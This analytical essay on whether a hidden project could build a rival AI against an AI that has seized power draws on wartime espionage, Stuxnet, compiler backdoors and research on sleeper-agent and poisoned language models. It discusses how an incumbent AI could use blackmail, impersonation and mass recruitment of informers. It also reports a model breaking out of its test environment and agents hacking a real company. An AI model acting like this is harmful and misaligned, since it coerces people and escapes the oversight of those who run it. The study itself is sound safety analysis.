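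At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Because turnover was high, about 485,000 people had taken part by August 1945, the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein estimates on his blog, Restricted Data (2013). The FBI checked workers' backgrounds. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, did not appear on maps. Its scientists lived behind fences, could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues and had to report unusual contacts.

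People talked about the Manhattan Project despite the secrecy. The project's official history, quoted in Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks from September 1943 onwards. In 1944 a Cleveland newspaper ran a story about a secret town in New Mexico. According to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. But most Americans knew nothing about it until the bombing of Hiroshima.

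Security officers thought they had done equally well against foreign spies. In a passage of the official history from 1944, they claimed that quick action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). One of their agents had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects.

OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US Department of Energy, dates the first Soviet reports of British and American interest in an atomic bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which was a clue that the work had become secret. An AI system in power could likewise watch for AI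 researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

| Source | What he passed on | When he began | When Western services identified him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | British atomic research, then detailed bomb designs from Los Alamos | Late 1941 | By January 1950, when he confessed |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | The implosion method, which uses explosives to compress plutonium, and other design details | November 1944 | Early 1950s |
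| David Greenglass, army machinist | Information on parts for the implosion bomb | Late 1944 | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer, army technician | Unclear, though he worked at Los Alamos | Probably 1944 or 1945 | 1955 |
| George Koval, Soviet officer in the US Army | Production of polonium and other bomb materials at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Probably 1944 or 1945 | 1950s |

American and British services identified all five only after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. The Soviet bomb was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945, and OSTI estimates that espionage brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The public learned of Hall in the 1990s, Koval in 2007 and Seborer in 2019. OSTI also lists sources whom nobody has identified, including a stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in 1944.

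In 1943 and 1944 the services found several other suspected sources at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago and dismissed or transferred them. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, describes Clarence Hiskey, a chemist whom the FBI and army intelligence identified years before the famous cases became public.

A project can stay out of the newspapers and still be known to its rival. A spy has good reason to keep the secret from everyone else, because publicity would end his access. His colleagues may notice nothing. According to Restricted Data, those who worked with Fuchs at Los Alamos had no idea he was a spy.

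The Americans found Fuchs mainly through Venona, a programme that decrypted Soviet cables. He then recognised a photograph of his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg and his wife refused to talk, so the chain stopped there. Venona also exposed Hall, and an informant exposed Seborer. A hidden project would find it much harder to uncover spies this way, because it would have little chance of reading an incumbent's internal messages or recruiting anyone close to the incumbent.

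### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly large conspiracies come to light. He wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing would require too many people to keep quiet. Let *N* be the number of people who know the secret and *p* the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes uses

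*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

as the yearly rate of fatal leaks. The chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − exp(−*φt*).

He estimated *p* from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The largest was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. A 50% chance over six years means *φ* = ln 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.116. Using the agency's 30,000 staff as *N* gives *p* = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly four in a million per person per year.

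The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate. A scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which involved only about 500 people, gave a rate 60 times higher, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴. Grimes used the lowest rate to favour the conspirators. That rate is probably far too low for PRISM, because few of the 30,000 staff can have known about the programme. However, he could study only conspiracies that failed, which might make his rates too high. He accepts this possibility but thinks his other choices outweigh it.

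At the lowest rate, a secret known to 1,000 people has about a 0.4% chance of exposure in one year, 2% in five years and 4% in ten. At the FBI rate, the chance is about 20% in the first year.

Five weeks after the original paper, Grimes (2016) fixed an error in it in *Correction*. The original formula implied that the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. When the number of conspirators changes over time, the formula has to add up the risk year by year, so *φt* becomes the integral of *φ* over time. Results for groups of constant size did not change.

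Because *φ* can never exceed 1, the formula gives even a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37% chance of lasting a year. The correction did not fix this other oddity, which makes almost no difference for groups of a few hundred.

### Why spies are a greater danger than leaks

Grimes's *p* covers only leaks that expose a conspiracy and leaves out discovery by outsiders. A foreign spy who had quietly reported on PRISM for all six years would not have counted. For a project hiding from an incumbent, such a spy does as much harm as a newspaper article, and may do more because the project's members don't know the secret is out.

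The known cases at Los Alamos give a rough estimate of the risk from spies. The laboratory opened in spring 1943 and probably had between 1,000 and 2,500 workers for most of the time until August 1945, which is 2,400 to 6,000 person-years. Four known spies worked there (Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer), or about one per thousand person-years. That is over 200 times Grimes's lowest leak rate.

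| People who know the secret | Public exposure within a year, lowest rate | Public exposure within a year, FBI rate | A spy within a year, Los Alamos rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 4.7% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 63% |

The last column rests on four cases at one laboratory. Its figures might be too low, because historians may not have found every spy. They may also be too high for a rival other than the Soviet Union, because the number of spies a project attracts depends heavily on how many people sympathise with the other side. The Soviet Union could draw on thousands of American Communists, many of them highly educated, and hundreds of Americans gave it secret information. Germany tried to build a spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its agents, and none of them penetrated the Manhattan Project.

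### The Englandspiel: a captured network that kept running

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents and weapons to resistance groups in occupied Europe. In March 1942 German counter-intelligence officers captured Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator in the Netherlands, and made him keep transmitting to London. They used his radio, and later those of other captured operators, to ask for more agents and supplies. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game.

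SOE had prepared for this by having each operator put agreed mistakes into his messages to show that he was free. Lauwers left them out, but London ignored the omission. He also worked the letters of the word "caught" into his transmissions, and nobody in London reacted. British aircraft continued to drop agents, and German officers were usually waiting on the ground to arrest them. The Germans captured 54 agents in all, and only four survived.

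SOE's head of codes, Leo Marks, noticed that messages from the Netherlands never contained errors, unlike those from agents elsewhere, who had to encode in a hurry and under stress. He sent a garbled message that an ordinary agent could not have decoded, and the reply suggested that German experts were handling the traffic. He wrote a report in January 1943, but nothing happened for months. When two agents escaped from prison that autumn and tried to warn London, the Germans sent a false message saying that the two had changed sides, and the British locked them up. The deception ended only on 1 April 1944, when the German officer in charge sent London a mocking farewell.

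Britain made a similar mistake from 1949 to 1955, when its intelligence service landed agents in Poland and the Baltic states to join resistance groups that Soviet security services had already infiltrated.

An incumbent that found a counter-AI project might likewise leave it running. It could identify new recruits as they joined, trace each chip delivery to its supplier and study the new model as it developed. It could also quietly damage the model, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest states might do to each other. The builders could not take the absence of a raid as evidence that they were safe, because even after three years they might be unable to tell whether the project was well hidden or closely watched.

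An AI would also make fewer of the mistakes that betrayed the Germans to Marks, since it could imitate a tired operator's errors as easily as his style. But the Englandspiel lasted two years mainly because London ignored warnings, and people who took them seriously might have ended it within weeks. Waiting would also be risky for the incumbent, because the project might finish its model sooner than expected. The incumbent would probably let a project run while the builders were collecting people and equipment, and stop it before a large training run ended.

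### How many people a hidden project needs

Staffing at small AI laboratories gives some idea of how many people a secret project might need. The French company Mistral AI credited 18 authors on the 2023 paper for its first model, which had 7 billion weights. DeepSeek trained its much larger V3 model on about 2,000 chips, and the technical report lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. OpenAI had about 375 employees shortly after it released ChatGPT.

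These companies bought nearly everything else from other firms, which made their chips, supplied their electricity and often ran their data centres. A hidden project would need its own people to obtain and repair chips, maintain power and cooling, and look after the site. If each researcher needs about one support worker, a team the size of DeepSeek's would grow to around 300 or 400, since the annotators and business staff would need less support.

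A group that only adapted an open-weight model could be much smaller, perhaps 20 to 50 people, and might later shrink further by using AI systems in place of some staff. At the Los Alamos rate, a project of 30 people has about a 3% chance of acquiring a spy in a year, and one of 350 has about a 30% chance. Over three years, the chances are roughly 9% and 65%.

A count of the people who could leak the secret should also include everyone who once knew it. The Manhattan Project could let workers leave because most had never known what they were building. A hidden AI team probably could not keep its engineers ignorant, so each person who left could still reveal the secret. Suppliers, landlords and relatives may also know part of it.

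Vetting would be much weaker than in a state project. A US security clearance investigation can take months or years because investigators review criminal and financial records and interview friends and family. An incumbent AI would hold such records and could change them. Even the FBI's wartime checks did not stop Koval, who had trained in the Soviet Union. Builders would therefore rely mostly on people they already knew well, which would make infiltration harder but limit the skills they could recruit.

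### What an AI could add to recruitment

A human intelligence officer can try to recruit only a few people at a time. The Stasi still recruited about one informer for every 85 East Germans, so a random group of 200 citizens would have included two or three on average. An incumbent AI running millions of copies could assign a separate copy to recruit each engineer in the world.

Suppose the incumbent AI asked everyone who might belong to a secret project to inform on it, and each member had an independent 1% chance of accepting. A project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of containing at least one informer, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. A project of 20 would have an 18% chance. If each member's chance of accepting were 0.1%, these figures would fall to 18% and 2%. Nobody knows the real acceptance rate, and it probably depends more on what people fear than on what the incumbent offers. Approaching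 so many people would also reveal that the incumbent was looking for something, which an AI that rules in secret might want to avoid.

**Blackmail** requires a damaging secret about the target, and human intelligence services often spend months looking for one. An incumbent AI with years of private messages, payments and location records could probably find one about almost anyone, and could threaten the person's family if it didn't. Loyalty tests would do little against this, because someone forced to inform may still believe in the project.

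**Impersonation** is already a common crime. Mulligan describes scammers who copy a relative's voice and ask for ransom money. An incumbent AI could pretend to be a colleague, or invent a resistance group to attract people who would join a real one. The British security service MI5 did something similar from 1942 until at least 1947. Its agent Eric Roberts posed as a German secret policeman and collected information on more than 500 people, mostly Nazi sympathisers. None of them ever found out. Roberts worked with only a few colleagues, but an AI could run thousands of such operations at once.

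**Persuasion** is a less certain way to recruit informants. According to Mulligan, the best models already rival people at persuasion in narrow settings, and they could tailor their approach to what they know about someone's beliefs and personality. But persuading a stranger on a political question is very different from persuading someone to betray friends to a hostile AI.

**Lie detection** might help the project more than the incumbent, because informers would be more common among recruits than project members are among engineers. In the earlier example, an incumbent that tested 10,000 engineers with 98% accuracy to find one project member wrongly flagged about 200 of them. If a project used the same test on 200 recruits to find one informer, it would flag about four innocent people and almost certainly the informer, so about 20% of those flagged would be guilty. But the incumbent might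 detain everyone it flagged. It could also coach its informers to pass the test, and a member whose phone was leaking information without their knowledge would pass too.

### What works in the project's favour

According to OSTI, the Soviet Union's sources in the Manhattan Project usually acted out of ideology, not for money, and most approached Soviet intelligence themselves. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew about the other two. A misaligned AI would probably attract far fewer volunteers, because few people would believe in its cause.

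The incumbent AI might also struggle to buy informers. Someone who sells a secret to a government can usually expect payment, because the government wants other people to come forward later. An AI that plans to do without human labour has less reason to keep its promises, so an informer who understood this would expect little reward. The builders and their families would also face the same danger from the incumbent, so helping it would harm the informer too. Fear could still outweigh these concerns. People have informed on their friends under many regimes they hated, and a threat to a child can make a parent inform whatever the parent believes.

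These advantages are weakest under Incumbent 1. A government that rules through AI could offer money, safety and status, and it would have supporters who thought it legitimate. A project hiding from it would be in a position closer to the Manhattan Project's against Soviet intelligence. Under Incumbent 3, informing might be impractical, since an AI that has no dealings with people gives them no obvious way to approach it and little reason to try.

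Small size is the project's most dependable protection. In a group of 30, everyone can know one another personally, and a newcomer stands out. It also helps that most people in a laboratory never need to handle the complete model. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security would apply only to small groups who work directly on the most advanced models.

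A member might still betray the project out of conscience. Hall said decades later that he had acted, at 19, because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Mulligan expects many potential sources in AI to have doubts about their own work because they are unsure how dangerous the technology may become. A member who came to believe that the counter-AI was no safer than the incumbent might expose it for a similar reason, even if the incumbent never approached them.

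## Working offline with computers that may be compromised

A project could fail because of its equipment even if all its members stayed loyal. It would depend on computers, programs and AI models that other people had made, some of them perhaps under the incumbent's control. An air gap would stop the incumbent from reaching these machines over a network, but it would not undo earlier tampering or stop someone from carrying something harmful into the building.

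### Why a connected site would be in danger

AI systems are getting much better at breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control completely. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

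A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. The second simulation concerns computers that run physical equipment, which data centres need for their power and cooling.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The latest models then beat the faster trend, though this may be a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

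The April test was easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The result shows that an AI can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. A hidden project might defend its network better, but an AI capable of taking power would probably also be a better attacker than Mythos Preview.

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose site developers use to download open-weight models. If a leading developer could not keep its own agents inside a test, a few hundred people in hiding should not rely on software barriers to keep an incumbent AI out.

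### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to damage uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant had been publicly known since 2002, but its control systems were not connected to the internet.

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the Natanz plant by posing as a mechanic from a front company. He supplied information about the plant and later brought Stuxnet in. This account rests on four unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

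A later version spread by itself. The attackers first infected computers at companies they believed worked for the nuclear programme, and contractors could then unknowingly carry it into the programme's facilities. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) points out that nearly every large industrial site depends on contractors who are good at a narrow technical job and bad at computer security.

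The early version of Stuxnet raised the pressure in the centrifuges while the control room's screens showed normal readings. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis by a specialist in industrial control systems, concludes that the attackers avoided a sudden disaster because Iranian engineers could have traced its cause. They wanted the centrifuges to wear out early and the engineers to doubt their own competence. Someone submitted a sample of the program to a public antivirus service in 2007, but nobody understood what it was. Security researchers identified Stuxnet only in 2010, after the attackers had become less careful.

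Estimates of the damage from Stuxnet vary. In *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, Bob puts the number of ruined centrifuges at about 2,000. Langner estimates that it delayed Iran's program by about two years but calls the actual outcome unclear, since other faults could explain the problems that inspectors saw in 2009. In the summer of 2010, Iran had about 5,000 centrifuges in stock, more than the 4,000 it was running.

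Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps misunderstood the attack, because Natanz already had one. The air gap still made the attack much harder, since the attackers needed years of preparation, an insider and detailed knowledge of the plant. An incumbent that had not found a project's site would lack that knowledge. But Langner also notes that a self-spreading program could reach secret sites its makers did not know about and help to identify them. A hidden project would therefore be at risk each time it brought in a new device or file, even if nobody suspected the project.

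### When the tools themselves are suspect

Before Stuxnet, Iran's opponents had supplied its nuclear programme with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment. Software makers can also sabotage their products in ways that even a careful buyer may be unable to detect. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

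Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates a login program. They then alter it again, so that it adds both changes whenever it translates a new version of the compiler. Once the altered compiler has been translated into machine code, they can delete the changes from its source code, because the machine code will keep passing them on. Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong.

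Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In the passage that Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes, he added that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in the instructions built into a processor. The tampering gets harder to find as the level gets lower.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a partial defense against the attack in Thompson's lecture. The user translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final version should match its machine code exactly. An attacker could escape this check only by altering both compilers in matching ways, so a project with several old compilers from different makers could be fairly confident in them.

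Chips are harder to check, because nobody can rebuild an accelerator from its design in a workshop. Accelerators from before the takeover are safer than new ones if the incumbent AI had no part in making them. But they need firmware (software stored in the device) and drivers (programs through which the operating system controls it). A project that installed new versions of these would run the incumbent's code on its old hardware.

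*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines similar weaknesses in American data centres, with China as the attacker. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It runs even when the server is off, and it can read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these controllers. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component's supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the part. A project hiding from an incumbent AI could control almost none of that supply chain.

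The brothers have a stake in the subject, because they run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, and they recommend expensive government measures. Many of their claims come from unnamed interviewees, and they have blacked out the details of the most serious attacks, so outsiders cannot check them. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims about its own security appeared outdated. It also quotes Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who agreed that American AI companies are badly matched against Chinese spies. The description of the controllers is easier to check than the claims about secret attack methods, and it matters most to a hidden project.

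An air gap would keep tampered parts from reporting what they found to the incumbent, but they could still spoil the work. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne uncovered Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that Paganini's *Fast16* (2026) tentatively links to the United States. It altered the results of engineering software, probably to mislead Iranian researchers. Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026) describes small, systematic errors and a separate mechanism that made a second machine confirm the wrong answer. Repeating a calculation on another infected computer would therefore not have exposed the errors.

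The builders could check a training run for similar errors by repeating a random 1% of its steps on chips from another maker, with separately written software. In a run of 200,000 steps, they would repeat 2,000. If sabotage affected one step in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one bad step would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. But different chips round numbers differently, so very small errors might pass as rounding. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of chip do not share a fault.

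### AI models with hidden behaviour

Most plans for a small project start from an existing open-weight model, which may carry a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase or topic. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave under particular conditions, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

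An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training text without touching the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues that this takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set is. A collection of 15 trillion tokens might contain 15 billion documents. If 1,000 poisoned documents were enough, they would make up one in 15 million, too few for a hidden team to find by reading. A new model trained on stored text could therefore still have a backdoor.

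Microsoft announced a scanner for such backdoors in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports, it found 36 of 41 tampered models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Suppose a project thought there was a 20% chance that its model had a backdoor of this kind. After a clean scan, the chance would fall to

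0.2 × (5 ÷ 41) ÷ (0.2 × (5 ÷ 41) + 0.8) ≈ 3%.

That would be a large improvement, but the tests covered models with at most 14 billion weights, and an incumbent could plant a behaviour subtler than a fixed response. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) examines a harder problem, using about 800 tampered models. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search automatically for a trigger never found the real one. Testing candidates one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included it in their list of about 24,000 candidates. A project would have to guess which candidates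 to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and some backdoors respond to a subject rather than to fixed words.

Other methods look for partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that pointed to phrases close to the real trigger in a rebuilt version of the Hubinger model, though none of the phrases set off the behaviour. Measurements inside similar models have distinguished planted misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, but only in models that researchers had tampered with themselves.

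Hidden loyalty to a particular person or group is especially hard to confirm. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who already knew whom a model favoured saw the behaviour in only 40% to 70% of their tests, and models with no hidden loyalty sometimes seemed loyal too.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem and large language models the hardest case. Microsoft's scanner does not repair models either, so the main remedy is to discard any model it flags, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. More specialised training has weakened backdoors in some experiments, but a project with only one capable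 model might have to use a suspect model or give up.

These tests look for behaviour that somebody planted. A model might also share the incumbent's aims because developers trained both in similar ways, or because the model learned from text written by an earlier version of the incumbent. Such a model would have no trigger for the tests to find. The danger grows if the project uses the model to write code or training data for its successor, because the model could pass on its faults much as Thompson's compiler did.

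The air gap would at least stop such a model from contacting the incumbent. Perrigo recounts a test in which an OpenAI model, after software failed to start, searched the network, found a security flaw and used it to leave its test environment. It could not have escaped this way without a network to search.

### What staying offline costs

AISI advises ordinary organisations to install security updates regularly. An air-gapped project could not do this easily, and every update it obtained would come from a world the incumbent controlled. Unpatched flaws would build up on its machines. They would matter little until something harmful got inside, and then the whole site might be defenceless.

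Any spare part made after the takeover could also be compromised, so storing spares beforehand would protect the project from tampering as well as tracing.

Companies can also call the manufacturer when a cooling system or network switch fails, but a hidden project could not let in contractors, given what happened at Natanz. It would need its own specialists in power, cooling, networks and chip software. At the Los Alamos rate, each extra 50 people would add roughly five percentage points to the yearly chance of a spy. Isolation would also slow the research, because staff could not look up new work or ask outsiders for advice.

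High security takes time even for rich companies. A 2024 study by RAND researchers defined five levels of protection for AI models, and the highest should withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. An expert who works with leading AI developers told Harris and Harris that those developers would need at least 18 months to two years to reach the fourth level, and would almost certainly need new buildings to reach the fifth. A small site could probably move faster, but would have far less money and fewer specialists.

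The greatest loss from working offline would be coordination between sites. Low-communication training still needs a connection, so a project that wanted both an air gap and a large model would have to put all its chips in one place, where their heat and power use are easiest to detect. Private cables might not help, because former cyber operatives told Harris and Harris that even dedicated fibre between data centres is highly vulnerable to attacks that states already use. Ten unconnected sites with 1,000 H100e each could be easier to hide. But each would need about 11 months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a single site with 10,000 H100e could finish in 33 days. The project would also end up with ten small models instead of one large one.

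## What secrecy costs in research speed and safety

Researchers in an open field get a lot of help from strangers. They can read about methods that failed elsewhere, other teams find mistakes in their papers, and their published results attract new colleagues. People building a rival AI in secret would lose most of this help. They would probably take longer to finish, and they would be more likely to build something unsafe without noticing.

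Secrecy inside a project can do even more damage than secrecy towards outsiders. Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information their own task needs, so that one spy or one arrest reveals little. Suppose a training problem has 20 plausible solutions, only one of which works, and a team needs a week to test each. Ten teams that share results can test them all within two weeks. If the teams can't talk to one another, each has to search alone, which takes ten or eleven weeks on average, and most of their tests repeat another team's work.

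### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, explains that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. Compartmentalisation suited many of the other parts, since operators at a uranium plant, for example, could watch dials and turn knobs without knowing what the plant was for.

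But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, insisted that the laboratory stay as academic as possible, and according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, he had some success. He held a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions heard about the whole laboratory's problems. Groves disliked the meetings but allowed them.

The physicist Richard Feynman's experience at Los Alamos suggests that secrecy can slow research. He took charge of young army technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. He recalled that they had solved three problems in nine months, and that after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. That is nine times as fast, but part of the gain may have come from changes in how the group used the machines, and the figures come from Feynman's memory.

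Openness also made the Soviet spies at Los Alamos more useful, because a physicist like Fuchs could learn about much more than his own task. A counter-AI team of 30 would hardly have to choose between faster research and limiting what a spy could reveal, since its members would all work on the same model. A team of 350 would have to choose, and at the Los Alamos rate it would have about a 30% chance of acquiring a spy each year. Its leaders might reasonably accept slower research.

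### American patents under secrecy orders

American patents from the Second World War give better evidence of how much secrecy slows research in general than stories from one laboratory can. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. Inventors had no right of appeal, and from 1941 those who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 patent applications, covering inventions such as radar, cipher machines and synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

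Most secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 might stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the effect of long secrecy. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and checked whether the gap between them depended on the filing date. He counted citations in later patents up to 1979 to measure how much other inventors built on each patent.

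Long secrecy reduced this follow-up work for firms that had no government contract for war research. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and it faded afterwards. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas. Patents that officials had reviewed and left public showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself probably caused the difference.

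Firms that had received many of the orders in a field were also less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Patent records cannot show for certain whether these firms did less research in that field or only stopped applying for patents.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of inventions by firms with war research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, which may be why secrecy affected them less. If so, a hidden project could avoid part of the damage by sharing freely among its own members, as Oppenheimer wanted.

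The study's citation record begins only in 1947, and Gross could not determine the effect on American invention as a whole, because the most affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war. But he found that the orders kept secrets well. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended.

### Reading what others publish

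Inventors under secrecy orders could not publish, but they could still read other people's work. A hidden project might likewise learn from everyone else's papers while publishing nothing. Its losses would then be fairly small. It would miss outside corrections and struggle to recruit, but it would not have to rediscover what others had already published.

A secret project can draw on open research only if that research survives the takeover. If a human government ruled only part of the world, researchers elsewhere would keep publishing, and the project could collect their papers and code. An incumbent that controlled the whole world could ban AI research, or let it continue and plant false results in it.

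Working alone could make training much slower. Ho and colleagues found that the compute required to reach a given level of performance fell 2.8-fold per year, or nearly eightfold over two years. If a project working alone took two years to make the progress the whole field used to make in one, its requirement would fall only 2.8-fold. On the same hardware, its training run would take 2.8 times as long as that of a team that could still read all the field's research. A project of a few hundred people would probably progress even more slowly.

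### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long secrecy can hinder a large research effort. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that success in making such weapons depends on how a programme organises its work and whether its people can pass on what they know, as well as on material and information. Covert programmes have more trouble with this because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

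Much of the knowledge is tacit, so people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s with leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from specialists at another Soviet institute. American weapons scientists, who started with no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

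The Soviet authorities avoided direct links between the institutes in their biological weapons programme so that each person would know little about the whole. This caused serious problems when one institute tried to produce in bulk what another had grown in a laboratory. Secret police agents worked inside the facilities and reported on progress, according to a book review from the Arms Control Association. Staff who feared punishment for failure sometimes reported fake results. The programme ran for about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but its work on genetically engineered diseases, the main aim of its last two decades, did not get beyond early research.

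The Soviet programme was much better at making weapons from known diseases. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the same book, cite an estimate that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. They also list central planning, shortages and political interference among the causes of the programme's failures, so secrecy explains only part of them. The American programme also achieved little, and it suffered from poor coordination and low priority.

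AI research should suffer less from this problem, because a team can copy training code exactly, whereas living organisms behave unpredictably and skill with one disease may not transfer to another. But engineers learn from experience what to do when a long training run goes wrong, and few people have run a large one. A hidden project without any of those people would have to learn from its own failures, using scarce chips. Like the Soviet programme, it might do fairly well with known methods and poorly with new ones.

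An incumbent AI could slow a secret project without finding it, by making the project more afraid of being found. Ouagrham-Gormley's book suggests that governments play on a covert programme's fear of informers and inspections, so that it moves its laboratories, splits its teams and stops them from talking to each other. An incumbent could spread rumours of informers in every group it suspected, and the real project might then compartmentalise itself more than it needed to.

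### When secrecy helps research

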